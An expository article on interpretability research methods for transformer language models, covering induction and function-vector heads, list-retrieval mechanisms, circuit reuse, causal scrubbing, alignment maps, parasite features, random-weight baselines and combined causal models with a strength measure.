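The most telling result came from asking the models to copy whole sentences. With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a literary sentence, moving some phrases and dropping others but keeping the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. If literal induction were the only way to copy, removing it should have produced gibberish or unrelated text.

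This version needs more parts than the original account of induction, and it separates the heads less cleanly than their names suggest. In Llama-2-7b, one of the strongest token induction heads also attends to the ends of words. Removing token induction heads gave less clear results in EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9b. The two groups of heads were also harder to tell apart when every word was a single token.

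### Copying an answer and inferring a task

Some uses of context can't be copying. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a good model answers "small", which isn't in the prompt. Researchers have linked this ability to function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then insert a head's average output from intact prompts for the same task and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

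In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both measures and took the top 2 per cent on each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But heads in either group typically scored higher on the other measure than 90 to 95 per cent of the model's heads.

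This correlation had misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models got worse at learning tasks from ten examples, which seemed to confirm that induction was responsible. But when they spared any head that was also among the top function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage.

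Yin and Steinhardt's result conflicts less with the 2022 results than it seems to, because Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads in their larger models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning covers at least two abilities, and the evidence supports it much better for improving predictions later in the context than for performing tasks.

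Translation uses both function-vector heads and concept induction heads, and Feucht and colleagues separated what each contributes. They took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they transferred the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model translated the same word into a different language. A researcher who knows only that attention copies something has no reason to expect either result.

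A head's function can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had earlier scored highly on induction, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but note that some function-vector heads never went through an induction stage.

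### Retrieving one item from a list

Even when the answer is in the prompt, a model can find it in several ways. For example, a model might be given the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. The prevailing view was that models use position, identifying Tim's group as the fourth and retrieving the food or drink from that group. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) proposed two further possibilities. In the lexical mechanism, the model retrieves the item bound to the name "Tim". In the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer to "tea" that it has already formed.

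The question of who loves tea shows why the reflexive mechanism isn't redundant. "Tea" comes after "Tim", and a token can't attend to later ones, so the model can't have stored anything about tea at Tim's position. It therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for the name attached to "tea", and needs another kind of pointer.

All three mechanisms give the right answer on an ordinary prompt. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. In one of their examples, the replacement activations come from a prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They paste these into the original prompt about Tim, at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer:

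| What the replacement activations carry | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |
| The position of Ann's group, which is second | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model had located the right group only approximately. The other two mechanisms were more exact, and which one mattered more depended on whether the answer came early or late within its group.

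A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would give the same result in this experiment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the replacement prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the original prompt. If the activations held the answer, the model should output "cod", but if they held a pointer, it would have no target in the original prompt. The model didn't output "cod" after this swap, but it did when they made the same swap one layer later, after retrieval.

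Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms into one causal model, which assigns each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = position term, a bell curve centred on the group that position selects
 + lexical weight, if i is the group that the name selects
 + reflexive weight, if i is the group that the pointer selects

The bell curve's width varies along the list, so position can be exact at the ends and vague in the middle. The weights and widths were fitted to 70 per cent of the swap data, and the rest was used for checking and testing. On one task, the combined model's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the actual ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 from treating every group as equally likely.

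Position alone scores low partly because its predictions are overconfident, as the follower claim's are when it assigns 0.9 to one token and is often wrong. The prevailing view, as tested here, assigns all its probability to a single group. A version that still uses only position, but allows it to be imprecise, scores between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer is within its group. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing for uncertainty, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms.

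The combined model predicts far more than "it copies from the list" does, but it needs a separate lexical and reflexive weight for each position, and it covers only prompts in which a question asks for one of several bound items. Within that range it holds up fairly well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although they ran all ten tasks on only two of those models. The pattern still held when they added filler sentences between the groups to make the text ten times longer. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and information about position had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

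### Heads shared between tasks

If researchers keep splitting copying into more mechanisms, they could end up with a separate explanation for every task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether GPT-2 Medium uses the same attention heads for two tasks that look different.

In one task, Robert and Matthew are at a school, Robert gives a ring to somebody, and the model has to continue with "Matthew". Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer the mover heads away from "Robert", and the mover heads copy the other name. In the other task, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. Some heads again detect the repeated word, which is now the object's name. But then other heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content-gatherer heads,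 direct the mover heads towards the right colour instead of away from the wrong ones.

Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78 per cent) were important for both. The name task also used three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The colour task used three content-gatherer heads instead. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share only about two. But some heads might be important for almost any task, which would also raise the overlap above chance. Merullo and colleagues point out that in GPT-2 Small, a circuit other researchers found for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the name circuit. They also admit that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

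An overlap of 78 per cent could reflect a shared mechanism, but the heads could also do one thing with names and something else with colours. Researchers can tell which by using the description of what a head does in one task to predict what will happen in the other.

GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over the right colour as well as the wrong ones, so they didn't help. The description from the name task implies that if the inhibition heads attended only to the wrong colours, the mover heads would attend less to those colours. Merullo and colleagues tested this by splitting the attention of the inhibition heads and the negative mover head equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

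The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours. The negative mover head directly lowers the score of any token it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. The response of the mover heads is better evidence. These heads were not altered, but their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 per cent on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or increased. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. If the inhibition heads worked only on names, the mover heads should not have responded in this way.

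The broad description "Inhibition heads steer mover heads away from the tokens they attend to" was useful because it covered both names and colours and still predicted which other heads would change and in what direction. "Both tasks use attention to copy" also covers names and colours, but it would have been true even if the mover heads hadn't responded.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming either that a model will reuse a set of heads in a new setting or that it won't. The paper selected heads using symbolic prompts and then measured their effects on prompts in ordinary language. The effects were positive, which supports partial reuse. But both sets of prompts asked for a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might have been processing the evidence in both cases or only helping to produce the words "yes" and "no".

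## Why intervention tests can pass an empty hypothesis

Researchers change a network's activations to catch explanations that fit its outputs but are wrong about its internal steps. An explanation with no content can still get a perfect score, either because it leaves nothing to test or because the alignment map is flexible enough to make any hypothesis fit.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety research organisation, introduced a general way to test hypotheses about a network's internal steps. The researcher draws the network as a diagram of steps, draws her hypothesis as a simpler diagram, and states which steps correspond. She then replaces activations wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement should make no difference:

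- At a step that appears in the hypothesis, she can use the activation from any other input that gives this step the same value.
- Everywhere else, she can use the activation from a random input.

The researcher works back from the output to the input, making as many replacements as the hypothesis permits, and then checks whether the network's average loss has changed. Interchange interventions usually test whether the output changes in a predicted way, but here the prediction is that the network will perform as well as before.

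Suppose the network that adds three digits gets its output by adding the values at two locations, L and M. The hypothesis is that L holds x + y and M holds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can take L from any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and M from any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 5, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If L instead holds y + z and M holds x, the network outputs 11 + 7 = 18. There are 40 possible sources for L and 100 for M, so the hypothesis permits 4,000 combinations for this input alone, any of which could refute it.

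Suppose a researcher treats the whole network as one box that turns x, y and z into the output, and her hypothesis is a single matching box. The method allows this because researchers can group several steps into one before they start. She then has no separate activations to replace, and she can replace the input only with an identical one. The loss therefore stays the same and the hypothesis gets a perfect score, whatever the network does inside the box. A causal model with no internal structure passes interchange interventions for much the same reason.

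Redwood Research compares a hypothesis to an "intervention blacklist", because the tester makes every replacement the hypothesis doesn't rule out. The one-box hypothesis rules out every replacement that would change anything, so no result can contradict it.

If a network never makes mistakes, an even emptier hypothesis passes. The method treats the network and the calculation of its loss as one computation, and it accepts any redrawing of that computation that gives the same result for every input. When the loss is always 0, it accepts "output 0", even though this leaves out the network entirely.

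### How much detail is enough

Most hypotheses have more content than an empty one but still leave many details unspecified. Suppose part of a network computes whether a number is even. It could check the last digit, or it could halve the number, round down, double the result and compare it with the original number. If the hypothesis has a single box for this part, labelled "is it even?", it gets the same score whichever method the network uses.

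To find out which method the network uses, the researcher has to add a box for the last digit. When the network is given 34, she can replace the activation at that step with the one from 74, which also ends in 4. If the network stores half the number there, this replaces 17 with 37, and the network doubles 37, gets 74 instead of 34, and classifies 34 as odd. The difference could matter later, because the two methods may agree on every number she tested, but a network that halves numbers is more likely to fail on a thirty-digit number than a network that only checks the last digit.

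Even at a step that the hypothesis mentions, the test doesn't check the form in which the network stores the value. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing checks only whether a step in the network groups the inputs in the same way as the matching step in the hypothesis, which isn't strict enough to rule out every incorrect hypothesis. For example, a location that holds x + y groups the thousand inputs in the same way as one that holds 100 − x − y.

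The organisation suggests starting with a broad hypothesis, which will fit easily, and making it more specific while watching the score. This is a sensible way to find how much detail a hypothesis can take before it fails. Its researchers also prefer the more specific of two otherwise equal explanations. But causal scrubbing includes no definition of specificity, so they can't tell from the score when they have added enough detail.

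One reply is that the method was never meant to grade explanations. Researchers use it to derive a demanding prediction from the hypothesis, that a large set of replacements will leave the average loss unchanged, and compare this prediction with what happens. On this view, the one-box hypothesis hasn't passed a hard test, because its prediction couldn't have failed. This is a fair description of the method, but researchers still have to judge how demanding the prediction was, because a score of 100 per cent doesn't show whether it could have failed.

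The one-box hypothesis would also pass a harsher test, in which a researcher looks for the most damaging permitted replacements instead of choosing them at random. It permits only one replacement, which changes nothing. The harsher test would catch some other false hypotheses, which pass because random replacements raise the loss on some inputs and lower it by the same amount on others. Comparing the outputs one by one would catch those too, but it would also penalise a good explanation for failing to predict noise.

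### Loss recovered and a constant guess

The result of causal scrubbing is often given as a percentage:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is the intact network's loss, and the scrubbed loss is its loss after the replacements. Researchers calculate the shuffled loss by pairing each of the network's answers with the correct label for another, randomly chosen input. A hypothesis therefore scores 100 per cent if the replacements leave the loss unchanged and 0 per cent if they raise it as much as shuffling does.

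Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while another head checks that no bracket closes too early. The string "())(" passes the first two checks but fails the last, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match. The researchers then added claims about how the heads perform these checks. Accounts differ on whether the final version of the hypothesis recovered 72 or 80 per cent of the loss.

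Both figures sound respectable, but only 26 per cent of the strings were balanced. Someone who never looked at the strings and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have an average loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573 nats

When the scrubbed network recovered 72 per cent, its loss was 1.22 nats, more than twice that of the constant guess. If the intact network's loss was close to zero, the shuffled loss was about 4.4 nats. Recovering 80 per cent would then mean a loss of about 0.9 nats, still worse than the constant guess, which would itself recover 87 per cent.

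The shuffled loss is high because the network's predictions are confident, and confident predictions add a lot of loss when they are wrong. A guess that contains no information about any particular string looks good compared with such a poor baseline.

The bracket hypothesis may still have value despite this result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scrubbed network classified 80 per cent of the strings correctly with almost no loss and lost 6 nats on each of the others. Its average loss would be 1.2 nats, even though it would be right more often than a constant guess of "unbalanced", which would be right 74 per cent of the time. If it had given each of its answers a probability of 0.8, its average loss would have been only 0.50 nats. The scrubbed network may therefore have kept useful information but been overconfident. Readers can judge this only if researchers report the constant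 guess and the network's accuracy alongside the loss recovered.

### When the map does the work

In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which steps in the network correspond to which steps in the hypothesis, but not how activations represent values. A test for causal abstraction needs an alignment map that specifies how they do. Researchers often train this map by running many swaps and adjusting it until the network's outputs match the simple model's as closely as possible.

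Such a map translates the activations into new coordinates. The researcher replaces the values of some coordinates with their values from another input, then uses the inverse map to turn the result back into activations for the rest of the network to process. The map has to be reversible so that applying it and then its inverse, without a swap, leaves the activations unchanged.

If any reversible function will do, the test is useless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map matches a network perfectly to any algorithm for its task, provided that:

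- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

They consider these assumptions reasonable, though they accept that real networks can break the ones about activations.

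The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. In the adding example, suppose the network adds y and z first, but the hypothesis is that it adds x and y first. Since each input produces different activations, the map can recover x, y and z from them, add x and y itself, and put the sum in a coordinate called S. The other coordinates record the input. When the researcher changes S from 3 to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), the inverse map returns activations that make the rest of the network output 12. A table with 19,000 entries would be enough to do this, one for each combination of the 1,000 inputs and the 19 possible values of S.

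Another table would work equally well for the hypothesis that the network adds x and z first. The swap from (2, 4, 9) can distinguish these hypotheses only if the map can't do the addition itself.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers could find such maps by training. They compared three kinds:

| Map | What it does before the swap | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
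| Identity | Leaves the neurons as they are | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Linear | Rotates or reflects the activations | Variables lie along straight directions |
| Non-linear | Transforms the activations with a reversible neural network | Variables can take almost any form |

One task is to decide, given four objects, whether the first two and the last two have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In a small network that had learned the task, linear maps could locate the two comparisons in early layers, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third. This pattern suggests that the network makes the comparisons early and then stores the result in another form. Non-linear maps showed no such pattern, because their accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with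 random weights.

But training didn't always find a map. For an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable map exists.

The other main experiment used the Pythia language models and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still align them with the algorithm. For models with random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so it doesn't cover these cases.

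The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's own performance and approached 100 per cent only at the end.

An easy way to identify models that never learned the task is to run them without a swap. The map and its inverse then cancel out, so the model gives its usual wrong answers no matter how powerful the map is. But this check can't detect a false account of how a successful model gets its answers.

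Testing the map on new material is more useful. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The map had learned to manipulate activations for particular names rather than finding a variable for word order. A held-out test isn't always enough, though, because the maps in the main experiments did well on examples they hadn't seen.

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so. The results for the largest Pythia model seem to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

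### Parasite features

A linear map can't contain the table of 19,000 entries, but it can still produce a false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the normal way. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output, but a linear map can make it look as if gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

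A version with invented numbers shows how. Let g be the extra neuron's value, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let n be the activation that controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. The map translates these into two new coordinates:

u = g

w = n − g

For "The man next to the counter", both g and n are −1, so u is −1 and w is 0. The researcher replaces u with its value for "The woman next to the counter", which is +1. Translating back gives g = u = 1 and n = w + u = 1, so the model writes "are". The extra neuron still has no effect on anything, but the map has passed the change in g to n.

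Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that changes the output, although the model doesn't use one to control the other. They prove that a linear map can combine the two directions this way if the inputs are separated cleanly enough, and prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for maps that only rotate the activations. They also trained a map that made gender appear to control verb number in a real model, Pythia-1b.

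Nobody would believe that hypothesis, because the unaltered model writes "The woman next to the counter is". A more plausible hypothesis is that a model has a variable for carrying in addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and gives 91. If the model has such a variable, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers failed to produce this effect in Meta's Llama-3.1-8b with maps that only rotate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed the map to stretch and skew two dimensions after the rotation, and the swaps worked.

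However, removing those two dimensions altogether lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing two random dimensions. The geometry also looked wrong. In the plane that the map had found, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. By contrast, for real agreement between subjects and verbs, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Using the same separation between sums, it was even possible to change the answer by amounts other than ten, so absurd hypotheses about carrying could pass too.

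This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use these two dimensions to carry, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal. The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be causally independent, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that causal independence is hard to define. Gender and verb number are independent in grammar, but carrying and adding ten do belong together in arithmetic, so there the diagnosis rests on the removal experiment and the geometry. Llama might still store a variable for carrying in a non-linear form.

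### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some came out positive by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model from Google. They gave it random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activations still correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance.

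The probe's success is less absurd than the salmon result. A network with random weights scrambles its input but can preserve most of the information in it, so a probe may be able to learn which words occur in good reviews. This would not show that the network itself had learned anything about sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues propose such networks as a baseline. A researcher applies the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights, and checks whether the result for the trained network is clearly better. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many effects much smaller. In the experiment with names, a perfect score with a non-linear map is no evidence about a trained model, because the map scores just as well on an untrained one.

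Méloux and colleagues themselves call this comparison a very low bar, and some bad explanations pass. A parasite feature might pass because the map uses a direction that controls verbs or sums, which a network with random weights may lack. A hypothesis that only restates behaviour passes easily. For example, "The output is x + y + z" matches a trained adding network on every input and a random one on hardly any, so the comparison makes it look well supported even though it includes no claim about the intermediate steps.

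Intervention tests can pass an empty hypothesis because the evidence often doesn't single out one explanation. If a network has two parallel pathways that are each sufficient for a task, researchers can find one circuit that contains only the first and another that contains only the second, and both will pass the test. The more kinds of explanation a method allows, the greater the chance that a spurious one fits.

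### Constraints on hypotheses and on maps

Restricting the map does nothing for a hypothesis that has no content, and adding content to the hypothesis does nothing about a map that can fit whatever the researcher proposes:

| Constraint | Effect on a hypothesis with too little content | Effect on a map that is too flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Require an intermediate variable that takes the same value for different inputs | Excludes it | None |
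| Allow only linear maps | None | Makes it harder for the map to do the computation, but lets parasite features through |
| Test on new material, such as new names | None | Exposes a map that has memorised its examples |
| Repeat the test on random weights | Exposes it only if it would fit any network | Exposes a map that can do the task itself |
| Remove the activations that the map picked out | None | Exposes activations that the network hardly uses |

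The wording of the first constraint matters, because a hypothesis with an intermediate variable can be as empty as one without. A researcher could propose that one layer of the adding network holds x, y and z, and that the later layers add them. If everything the network computes passes through that layer, swapping the whole layer always produces the sum for the other input. Causal scrubbing can't refute the proposal either, since only an identical input gives the variable the same value. Restricting the maps wouldn't help, because the map here is the identity, which is the simplest one. By contrast, the hypothesis that L holds x + y would be wrong if the network handled (1, 2) and (0, 3) differently from that point on.

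## Counting only the inputs covered by a hypothesis with content

A hypothesis with no content gets a perfect score for faithfulness, so Pîslar and colleagues also report strength, the share of inputs that a researcher explains with a hypothesis that has content. A researcher can usually raise faithfulness by giving up strength, and readers can see from the two numbers how much she gave up.

### Seven models of one sum

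Pîslar and colleagues took GPT-2 Small and trained it further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. There are 1,000 possible inputs. They then wrote seven causal models of how it might do this, each with a single intermediate variable P:

| Model | Value of P | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X (Y and Z are similar) | x | P + y + z |
| XY (YZ and XZ are similar) | x + y | P + z |
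| XYZ | x + y + z | P |

For each model and each of the network's 12 layers, they trained a linear alignment map to find a small part of the layer's activity that behaves like P when swapped. They limited this part to at most 256 of several thousand dimensions.

XYZ, the trivial model, predicts that a swap will produce the other input's answer. It was perfectly accurate at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. A location can pass this test by holding x, y and z separately, since replacing all three numbers also replaces their sum. The result shows, as Pîslar and colleagues point out, that 256 dimensions are enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer, but it doesn't reveal any step in the addition.

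The other six models did well at some layers and badly at others. Up to layer 4, the maps could locate x, y and z separately. By layer 11, only the trivial model still worked. In between, all six were partly accurate, and XY and Z did best. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that XY beat YZ and XZ because GPT-2 can attend to x when it processes y, but not to z, which comes later.

It is no coincidence that XY and Z did well together. If we assume ideal maps, we can work out which models should pass for each thing a layer might hold:

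| What the layer holds | Non-trivial models that pass |
|---|---|
| x, y and z separately | All six |
| x + y, and z | XY and Z |
| y + z, and x | YZ and X |
| x + z, and y | XZ and Y |
| Only x + y + z | None |

XY passes in the first row because replacing x and y separately also replaces x + y. XY's success at a layer therefore does not show that the network has already added x and y, unless X and Y both fail at that layer.

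### Combined models

A model that matches the network on 70 per cent of swaps could be mostly right, or it could be a misleading account of the whole network. Pîslar and colleagues propose that the network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so that no single model fits them all. They define a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups called cells and applies a different model to each.

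In their illustration, the network adds x and y first if x is at most 3, adds y and z first if x is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if x is larger. For the input (2, 5, 4), the variable for x + y has the value 7 and the output is 7 + 4 = 11. The variables for the other two cells have no value.

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs)

The illustration assigns the 400 inputs with x above 6 to the trivial model, so its strength is 0.6. Assigning every input to the trivial model would give perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. If every input were assigned to XY instead, strength would be 1, but faithfulness would be only as high as XY's accuracy on all the inputs.

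### Assigning inputs to models

Pîslar and colleagues build an evaluation graph for each model to decide which inputs it should cover. Every input is a point in the graph. Any two inputs allow two swaps, one in each direction, and the weight of the line between them is the fraction of those swaps on which the network matches the model (0, 0.5 or 1). A model's accuracy on a set of inputs is the average weight over all pairs in the set.

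The researcher chooses a minimum accuracy, the threshold, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each non-trivial model, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph, starting with the best connected.
2. Go down the list and keep each input if the accuracy of the kept set stays at or above the threshold.
3. Find the model with the largest kept set and assign those inputs to it.
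4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no model can take any more, then assign the rest to the trivial model.

The paper's main text instead says that the second step adds inputs until the next one would make the accuracy exceed the threshold. This must be a slip, because the threshold is a minimum, and the pseudocode keeps an input only if accuracy is at or above it. In the paper's worked example, the algorithm also skips an input that fits badly and goes on to the next, rather than stopping.

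Here is an invented example with six inputs, A to F, and two models:

| Pair of inputs | Weight for XY | Weight for YZ |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D | 1 | 0 |
| A–D | 1 | 0.5 |
| A–E, C–E | 0.5 | 0 |
| D–E | 0 | 1 |
| E–F | 0 | 0.5 |
| All other pairs | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.9, XY can cover A, B and C, which match perfectly. Adding D would lower the average to 5/6, or 0.83, and E or F would lower it further. YZ can cover only D and E. XY's set is larger, so A, B and C go to XY. In the second round, D and E go to YZ, and F goes to the trivial model. The combined model has a strength of 5/6, compared with 3/6 for XY alone and 2/6 for YZ alone.

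Lowering the threshold to 0.8 reduces strength to 4/6, even though the previous assignment would also have met the lower threshold. The algorithm now assigns D to XY as well, which leaves E with no partner under YZ. It greedily takes the largest set available in each round and never revises earlier choices, so it may not find the best combination.

### Results at four thresholds

Pîslar and colleagues ran the algorithm on layer 7 of the adding network with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the higher thresholds, combining XY with X or Y covered more inputs than any of those models alone. The same was true of combining Z with YZ or XZ, and the combination of all the models was the strongest overall. At 0.8, the single models covered as many inputs as the combinations.

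If the assignment is good, combined models are guaranteed some advantage, because a combination can always leave one of its models unused. The size of the advantage is therefore more informative than its existence, and the paper reports figures for it on the second task.

In that task, GPT-2 Small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Each expression contains two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and three places where a "not" may or may not appear, which makes 64 inputs. The network could work out the part in brackets first and then apply the outer "not". Or it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns this example into "X or not Y". Pîslar and colleagues split both methods into models with one intermediate variable and tested them at layer 10:

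| Variables in the combined model | Inputs covered at full faithfulness | Single models |
|---|---|---|
| X, and X after its own "not" | 75% | 50% or less |
| Whether X has its own "not", and X after both its own and the outer "not" | 88% | Under 50% |

At a threshold of 0.8, every single model covered all 64 inputs.

These figures look less impressive when compared with a location that has no effect on the output. Swapping activations there never changes the network's answer, so the network matches the model whenever the model also predicts no change. Half of all swaps replace X with the same truth value. In half of the remaining swaps, X doesn't matter because the other side determines the answer, for example when it is false and the expression uses "and". Such a location therefore matches the X model on about 75 per cent of swaps, not far below the lowest threshold.

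The useless location also does well at full faithfulness. It passes every swap among the 32 inputs on which X makes no difference to the answer, so the X model has a strength of 50 per cent. The model for X after its own "not" can then cover 16 of the remaining inputs, all of which give its variable the same value. Together, the two models cover 75 per cent of inputs, the same as in the first row of the table.

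The locations Pîslar and colleagues found may still have had some effect, since every model reached at least 0.8 on all the inputs, slightly better than a useless location would do. But covering 75 per cent of the inputs is not in itself evidence of a mechanism. The 88 per cent in the second row is better evidence, because two useless locations would still cover only 75 per cent. The addition task is less vulnerable to this problem because most swaps there should change the answer, so a useless location would let a single model cover only 100 of the 1,000 inputs at full faithfulness.

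### Looking for exact subsets

Earlier researchers had tried to find the inputs on which a hypothesis holds without exception. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a version of BERT that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but if "not" is removed from both, the second sentence implies the first. They proposed that BERT first computes the relation between the two words that differ, then reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

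They tested this on every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps at one location, and searched for subsets in which every swap had the predicted result. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. These are small shares of the total, but if the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would have been less than one in a hundred million. The largest subset used only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, such as "flowers", so it seems to reflect a coherent group of meanings.

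In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues turned this search into a graph problem. They took 1,000 examples from a harder inference task and connected two examples if the swaps in both directions succeeded. They then looked for the largest clique, a set in which every example is connected to every other. BERT, which solved 88 per cent of the task, had much larger cliques than an older type of network that solved 46 per cent.

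A clique corresponds to a cell with a threshold of 1. Pîslar and colleagues consider this standard too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs apart. They relax it with a lower threshold, and their combined models allow several cells instead of one.

But the older method had a safeguard that the evaluation graphs lack. Geiger and colleagues accepted a clique only if it contained at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer. A location with no effect fails on any such pair, so it can't produce an acceptable clique. Still, one pair is a very low requirement for a set of several hundred inputs. A stricter version of strength would calculate accuracy only from swaps that should change the output.

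### Models with unequal content

Strength also treats every non-trivial model as equally informative, and it relies on the researcher to identify the trivial one. Suppose she adds a candidate in which P is 2(x + y + z) and the output is P/2. With a suitable map, this model passes wherever the trivial one does. If she doesn't label it trivial, she can assign it all 1,000 inputs and report perfect faithfulness and a strength of 1 at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues note that anyone can add unlimited useless structure to an algorithm, but their definition of strength doesn't penalise it.

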